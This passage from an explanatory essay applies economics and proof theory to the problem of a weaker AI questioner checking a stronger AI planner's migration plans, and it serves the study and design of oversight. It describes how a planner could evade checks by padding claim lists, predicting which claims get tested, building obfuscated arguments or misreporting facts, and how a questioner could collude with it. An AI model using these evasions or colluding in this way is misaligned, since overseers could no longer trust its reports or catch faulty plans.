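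In Balakavi's solution, the model only extracted the products, quantities, budget and deadline from the call, and a short program compared them with the price list and the policy. This caught 28 of the 31 deals that the representative had misdescribed, and raised GPT-4o mini's overall score to 85%. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only four points, to 80%, which could be chance. Balakavi works for a company that sells software built this way, but also reports that the approach failed on a second task, which was to check price quotes against written company rules. The answer key had different answers for quotes with identical details, so no fixed program could match every answer.

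A questioner could adopt part of this method by asking for plain facts instead of assurances. For example, it could ask how many rows the restored table had, which a program can compare with the original, instead of asking whether the backup is reliable. The program still depends on those facts being true. If the sales representative had misstated how many units the customer wanted, the program would have calculated the wrong total and approved the deal.

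## What can be established without seeing the work

Economists and computer scientists have studied a more general form of the questioner's problem, in which a listener must make a decision based on what a better-informed speaker says. Their results are theorems, most of which assume that the speaker pursues its own goal perfectly and that the listener expects this. An honest planner will therefore often be more informative than these models predict.

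### Talk that costs nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's report of it. The sender can send any report without penalty, the receiver cannot check it, and the two may prefer different actions. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender then reveals, in effect, only a range that contains the number. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.

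For example, a migration might need anywhere from 0 to 10 hours of testing, with every length equally likely, and only the planner knows the number. The questioner wants all the needed testing done before it approves, and the planner wants to do one hour less. If the questioner believed exact figures, the planner would report an hour too few. The questioner would learn to add the hour back, the planner would then take off two, and soon the questioner could learn nothing from the figures.

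A vaguer report can still be credible. If each side's loss is the square of the distance from the number it prefers, the planner can report "under seven hours" or "over seven hours", and the questioner responds with the average of the range, 3.5 or 8.5. A planner whose migration needs exactly seven hours would like six, which is 2.5 hours from either response, so it has no preference between the reports. If the migration needs less than seven hours, the planner prefers the first report, and if it needs more, the second. No finer division of the range is credible. If the planner wanted to save 2.5 hours or more, even these two reports would carry no information.

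In the extreme case, a planner wants approval whether or not its plan is sound. It will defend a faulty plan with whatever words would win approval for a sound one, so a rational questioner learns nothing from what it says. But Crawford and Sobel found that reports become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. A planner that loses something when a migration fails is therefore more believable than one rewarded just for starting it.

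Lying may also carry a penalty for the liar, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies that case. A model trained to be honest may behave as if lying carried such a penalty, and a false story is harder to maintain when the answers to different questions have to agree.

### Facts the planner can prove

Silence is informative if the speaker can prove its statements. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them, perhaps because the customer can check his claims or because the law forbids lying. The salesman earns more when the customer buys more. Milgrom proved that the salesman still discloses everything relevant, because the customer assumes the worst about anything left out.

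Suppose the database has 40 tables, and the planner has a log it cannot forge that records how many it restored in a trial. A planner that restored all 40 will show the log. A planner that doesn't show its log can therefore be assumed to have restored at most 39, so a planner that restored 39 will show its log too, and so on down to one. Only a planner that restored none has nothing to gain by showing it. The questioner doesn't need to know anything about databases, as long as it treats a missing log as a failed restore.

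This assumes that the log reaches the questioner by a route the planner cannot tamper with. It also assumes that the questioner knows when the planner is holding something back, which Milgrom says amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes what happens when the questioner cannot know this. If a seller's tests sometimes produce no clear result, a seller with a bad result can keep quiet and pass for one with no result. GitLab's engineers had no result because nobody had tested the backups. An approval gate can deal with this by requiring a trial restore and treating a missing result as a bad one.

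The planner must also know what the questioner would consider good news. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that disclosure can fail when speakers are unsure what their audience wants. A company therefore has a further reason to tell the planner the questioner's standards of evidence, even if it hides the questioner's preferences.

People don't follow the theory fully. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Presumably some receivers were not suspicious enough for withholding to hurt the sender. Silence is also not always a bad sign. Bond and Zeng cite a study in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while somewhat lower-rated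 restaurants displayed theirs to stand out from worse ones.

Milgrom also considered a customer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the customer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The planner's reply about encryption and a second region fits this pattern. Both facts may be true and provable, but the planner chose them, so the questioner should assume any facts the planner left out are no more impressive.

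### Checking one fact out of two

A listener who can check even one fact can do better than one who can check none. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out the best way to use a single check. A speaker wants a listener to accept a request, whether or not it should be accepted. Whether it should be depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. For instance, someone who is hiring may have time to interview only one of an applicant's two previous employers.

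In their numerical example, the two facts are numbers between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the listener should accept only if they add up to at least 1. For a migration, the numbers might be scores for the backup and for a rehearsal of the move, where a thorough rehearsal can make up for a mediocre backup.

A listener who ignores the speaker can do no better than to check one number and accept if it is at least ½. This leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time. The alternative is to let the speaker choose which number to show, and accept if it is at least some threshold z, where z is ½ or more. The listener then rejects a good request if both numbers are below z but add up to at least 1, and accepts a bad one if one number reaches z but the other is too low. The probability of a mistake is

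(2z − 1)²/2 + (1 − z)²,

where the first term covers good requests rejected and the second covers bad ones accepted. It is lowest at z = 2/3, where it equals 1/6.

If the listener's threshold z is ½, the probability of a mistake is still 1/4. Letting the speaker choose which number to show helps only if the listener also raises the threshold, because the speaker will show the higher number. A higher threshold can reduce the probability of a mistake to 1/6, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule, however complicated, does better in this example. A questioner can likewise let the planner present its best evidence, provided that the questioner holds this evidence to a higher standard than evidence it selects itself.

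The listener sometimes does better by choosing at random what to check. In another example, there are three facts, each equally likely to be good or bad, and a request deserves acceptance if at least two are good. The speaker names two facts as good, and the listener checks one of them at random. The listener accepts every request that deserves it. A speaker with only one good fact has to name a bad one as well, and the listener catches it half the time. The listener makes a mistake 3/16 of the time, compared with 1/4 under the best rule that doesn't use chance.

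When two facts must both be good and the listener can check only one, no rule can eliminate mistakes. For example, an applicant who did well in only one of two previous jobs can claim to have done well in both. Whichever employer the listener calls, an applicant who did well only in that job will pass. Still, one random check can help a lot. If 90% of plans are sound and each depends on two facts, approving everything is wrong 10% of the time, while checking one fact at random is wrong at most 5% of the time.

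### Testing a plan's claims at random

Most plans rest on more than two facts, and a questioner cannot check any of them itself. But a company can have a separate tool run the tests, which would also meet the auditors' objection to relying on inquiry alone. The planner first commits to a list of 20 checkable claims, such as "last night's backup contains all 40 tables". The tool then picks some at random and tests them. If two of the 20 are false and the tool tests n of them, the probability of catching at least one is

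1 − (20 − n)(19 − n) / (20 × 19).

Five tests catch at least one falsehood 44.7% of the time, and ten tests 76.3%. It takes 16 tests to exceed 95%, so a company that wants near certainty has to test almost every claim. The calculation assumes that a test always detects a false claim.

The planner can weaken the check by padding its list. If it adds 180 true but trivial claims, ten tests catch at least one of the two false claims only 9.8% of the time. The check is also weaker if the planner can resubmit the same list unchanged after failing a test. It would then get past five random tests within three attempts 91% of the time.

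If the planner knows which five claims the tool will test, it can make those five true and put its falsehoods among the other 15. The tool then catches nothing, and its clean result is worse than no result because it gives false reassurance. So the planner has to commit, before the draw, to a list of claims that it cannot edit afterwards. A fixed set of tests becomes predictable after a few migrations. A random number generator is safer than letting the questioner pick "at random", because the planner might guess the questioner's choices, especially if both run on the same model.

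Predictable tests are less of a problem when a planner is sincerely wrong, because it isn't hiding anything. But a fixed list of tests will still miss any honest mistake it doesn't cover, every time it is used.

A questioner that recognises doubtful claims can do better than chance. In the table, it shortlists the eight claims it finds most doubtful, and the tool runs five tests in one of three ways. The percentages are the chances of catching at least one of the two false claims.

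| False claims on the shortlist | Five tests from all 20 claims | Five from the shortlist | Three from the shortlist, two from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 44.7% | 89.3% | 64.3% |
| One | 44.7% | 62.5% | 47.9% |
| Neither | 44.7% | 0% | 31.8% |

A good shortlist doubles the chance of success, but a planner that can predict the shortlist can reduce that chance to zero. Splitting the tests protects against this but gives up some of the shortlist's benefit.

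The questioner can also add claims to the list. Random tests cover only what the planner has claimed, and all 20 claims could be true even if nobody has tried to restore the backup. By asking "How do you know you could restore it?", the questioner gets the planner either to claim there was a trial restore, which the tool can test, or to admit there hasn't been one.

### Interactive proofs

A questioner can sometimes verify a claim just by asking questions, even if the planner is far more capable and entirely untrustworthy. For example, suppose a person who cannot tell red from green has two balls that feel identical, and somebody else claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks, "Did I swap them?" If the colours differ, the other person can always answer correctly. If the colours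 are the same, the other person can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) made this idea precise in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has limited time but can ask questions and toss coins. In an interactive proof, the verifier almost always accepts a true statement if the prover follows the procedure, and almost never accepts a false one, whatever the prover does. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to a proof explained in a lecture, where students can ask about the crucial points, whereas a proof in a book has to answer every possible question in advance.

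One of their examples works much like the coloured balls. The prover claims that a number x is not a square in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a number m. Each time, the verifier tosses a coin and squares a random number. If the coin lands tails, it also multiplies the square by x. It then sends the result to the prover and asks how the coin landed. If the claim is true, heads always produces a square and tails never does, and the prover has enough computing power to tell which it received. If the claim is false, both produce random squares and the prover has to guess.

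The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover, only the randomness of its own coin tosses. It also knows the right answer to each question before it asks, although it couldn't have established the original claim itself. The tosses have to stay secret in this example, but not in general. *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (1986) describes another kind of proof, due to László Babai, in which the prover sees the result of every toss. The prover still must not be able to predict future tosses, just as the planner must not know the tests before it commits to its claims.

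A company can give a small part of a plan this structure. Just before the nightly backup, a program could write a random six-digit code into the database, then delete it as soon as the backup finishes. The next day, the questioner asks the planner to restore the backup and report the code. A planner that never read the backup, and did not see the code in the live database or a log, has a one in a million chance of guessing it. The questioner only has to compare two numbers. But a correct answer proves only that the backup contains that record and that the planner could read it, not that the application would run on the restored data.

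Most of a plan is harder to verify this way. A prover who makes a false claim about the colours or about x has to guess in every round, but a false claim about one backup may not affect the answers to any other question. Nobody can generate questions with known answers about whether customers will tolerate an outage on Saturday night, or whether the company still needs the old tables.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

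Interactive proofs have a single prover. Debate adds an opponent, who can help the judge by narrowing a large dispute to one small claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a dispute about a long piece of code. The opponent objects to one function, then to one step in that function, and finally to the version of a library that the step uses. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

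The critic has to know where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. One debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. It divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so one of these claims must be false. But no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time, so the opponent can't tell which range to challenge. If it picks one anyway, the first debater splits that range into smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. This is an obfuscated argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose on their own in earlier experiments.

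If a questioner has to name a fault before it can withhold approval, a sufficiently complicated plan will pass. A migration plan with hundreds of linked steps could be complicated enough.

Prover-estimator debate puts the burden on the side that makes the argument. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives the probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a claim whose probability is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim, and after the last round a human judges a small piece of evidence directly. If the prover got the direction right, it gains more the further off the estimator's probability was.

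Suppose the prover presents 20 claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 5% chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only five percentage points. If the prover then presents another 20 claims for that one, the estimator will be off by at most a quarter of a point in the next round. The prover gains almost nothing from a flaw nobody can find, whereas in the older kind of debate it would probably have won.

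The drawback is that this method also rejects some sound arguments. It accepts only stable ones, in which small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. For a plan with 20 steps that all have to work, ρ is 20, so a 1% doubt about each step could mean a 20% doubt about the plan.

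An honest prover is guaranteed an average gain of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times it breaks down the claim and the last round is worth at most 1. With three breakdowns, the guaranteed gain is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but 1/160,000 if ρ is 20. Many migration plans are chains of steps, so they are a poor fit unless the planner adds backups or other ways to recover from a failed step.

The estimator also needs slightly more computing power than the prover, and the proof's limit on the estimator's work grows at least eightfold with each extra claim in a round. The estimator therefore does not model a questioner much weaker than its planner. The weak party in this scheme is the human judge, who sees a small part of the work. The results are purely theoretical, and an earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, an error that three of the paper's authors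 found and corrected.

A questioner that cannot name a fault in a plan can still refuse to approve it until the planner resolves the questioner's doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in code review, it is often easier to guess where bugs are likely and ask for tests than to find the bugs.

### Supervisors who side with the people they supervise

A company that relies on any of these methods also needs a questioner that wants the right decision. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) examined what happens if the supervisor can profit from a wrong decision. In his example, a worker makes parts for a firm, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. The firm itself cannot observe the quality in time to base anyone's pay on it.

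If the firm can see every payment, it can pay the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer has no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. But if payments can be hidden, a worker who would lose $100 because of a bad report can secretly offer the engineer $50 for a good one, leaving each of them $50 better off. In this extreme case, the firm learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire the engineer. Tirole expects most such favours not to involve money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations mostly sided with their workers and were a poor source of information about them.

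Two models that are both rewarded for approval don't need to exchange favours. A shared reward is easier to correct than bribery, because the company sets the rewards and can make the questioner's independent of whether the planner gets approval. This corresponds to the engineer's fixed wage, and no secret payment undoes it. The questioner might still be lenient if earlier training gave it a preference for finishing tasks. A fixed reward also gives it no reason to ask good questions. Tirole's model avoids this problem by taking the supervisor's effort as given.

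Another remedy is to base the supervisor's reward on a later outcome that reflects quality. This can be expensive with human supervisors, who want extra pay for taking on risk. *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion* (Faure-Grimaud et al., 2005) found that the cost of fighting collusion rises with the supervisor's dislike of risk. A model doesn't need extra pay for risk, but unreliable rewards make it harder to train. The larger difficulty is that a faulty backup may do no visible harm for years, so the company would have to test it deliberately.

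Tirole also argues that long relationships help people collude, which may be why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Replacing the questioner regularly, or clearing its memory, could stop it from getting used to a planner's stock phrases. But neither would remove a shared interest in approval, because a fresh copy of the same model has that interest from the start. Both would also erase the kind of memory of past failures that made the questioner in *Socrates* useful.

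Collusion can begin before the supervisor has anything to report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) describes a worker who can pay the supervisor to stop monitoring, instead of paying for a false report afterwards. A questioner could similarly collude by asking only easy questions. Its verdicts would then follow honestly from the answers, so the company would have to review the questions too.

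Tirole's theory also predicts weaker incentives and stricter rules. A planner that gains less from approval has less reason to seek a lenient questioner, although it may also put less effort into its plans. Impersonal rules apply most directly to agents. The company could require a program to confirm a trial restore before any migration, and not let the questioner waive this. The planner could then not talk the questioner out of the requirement, but the questioner also could not make an exception for a table that nobody needs.
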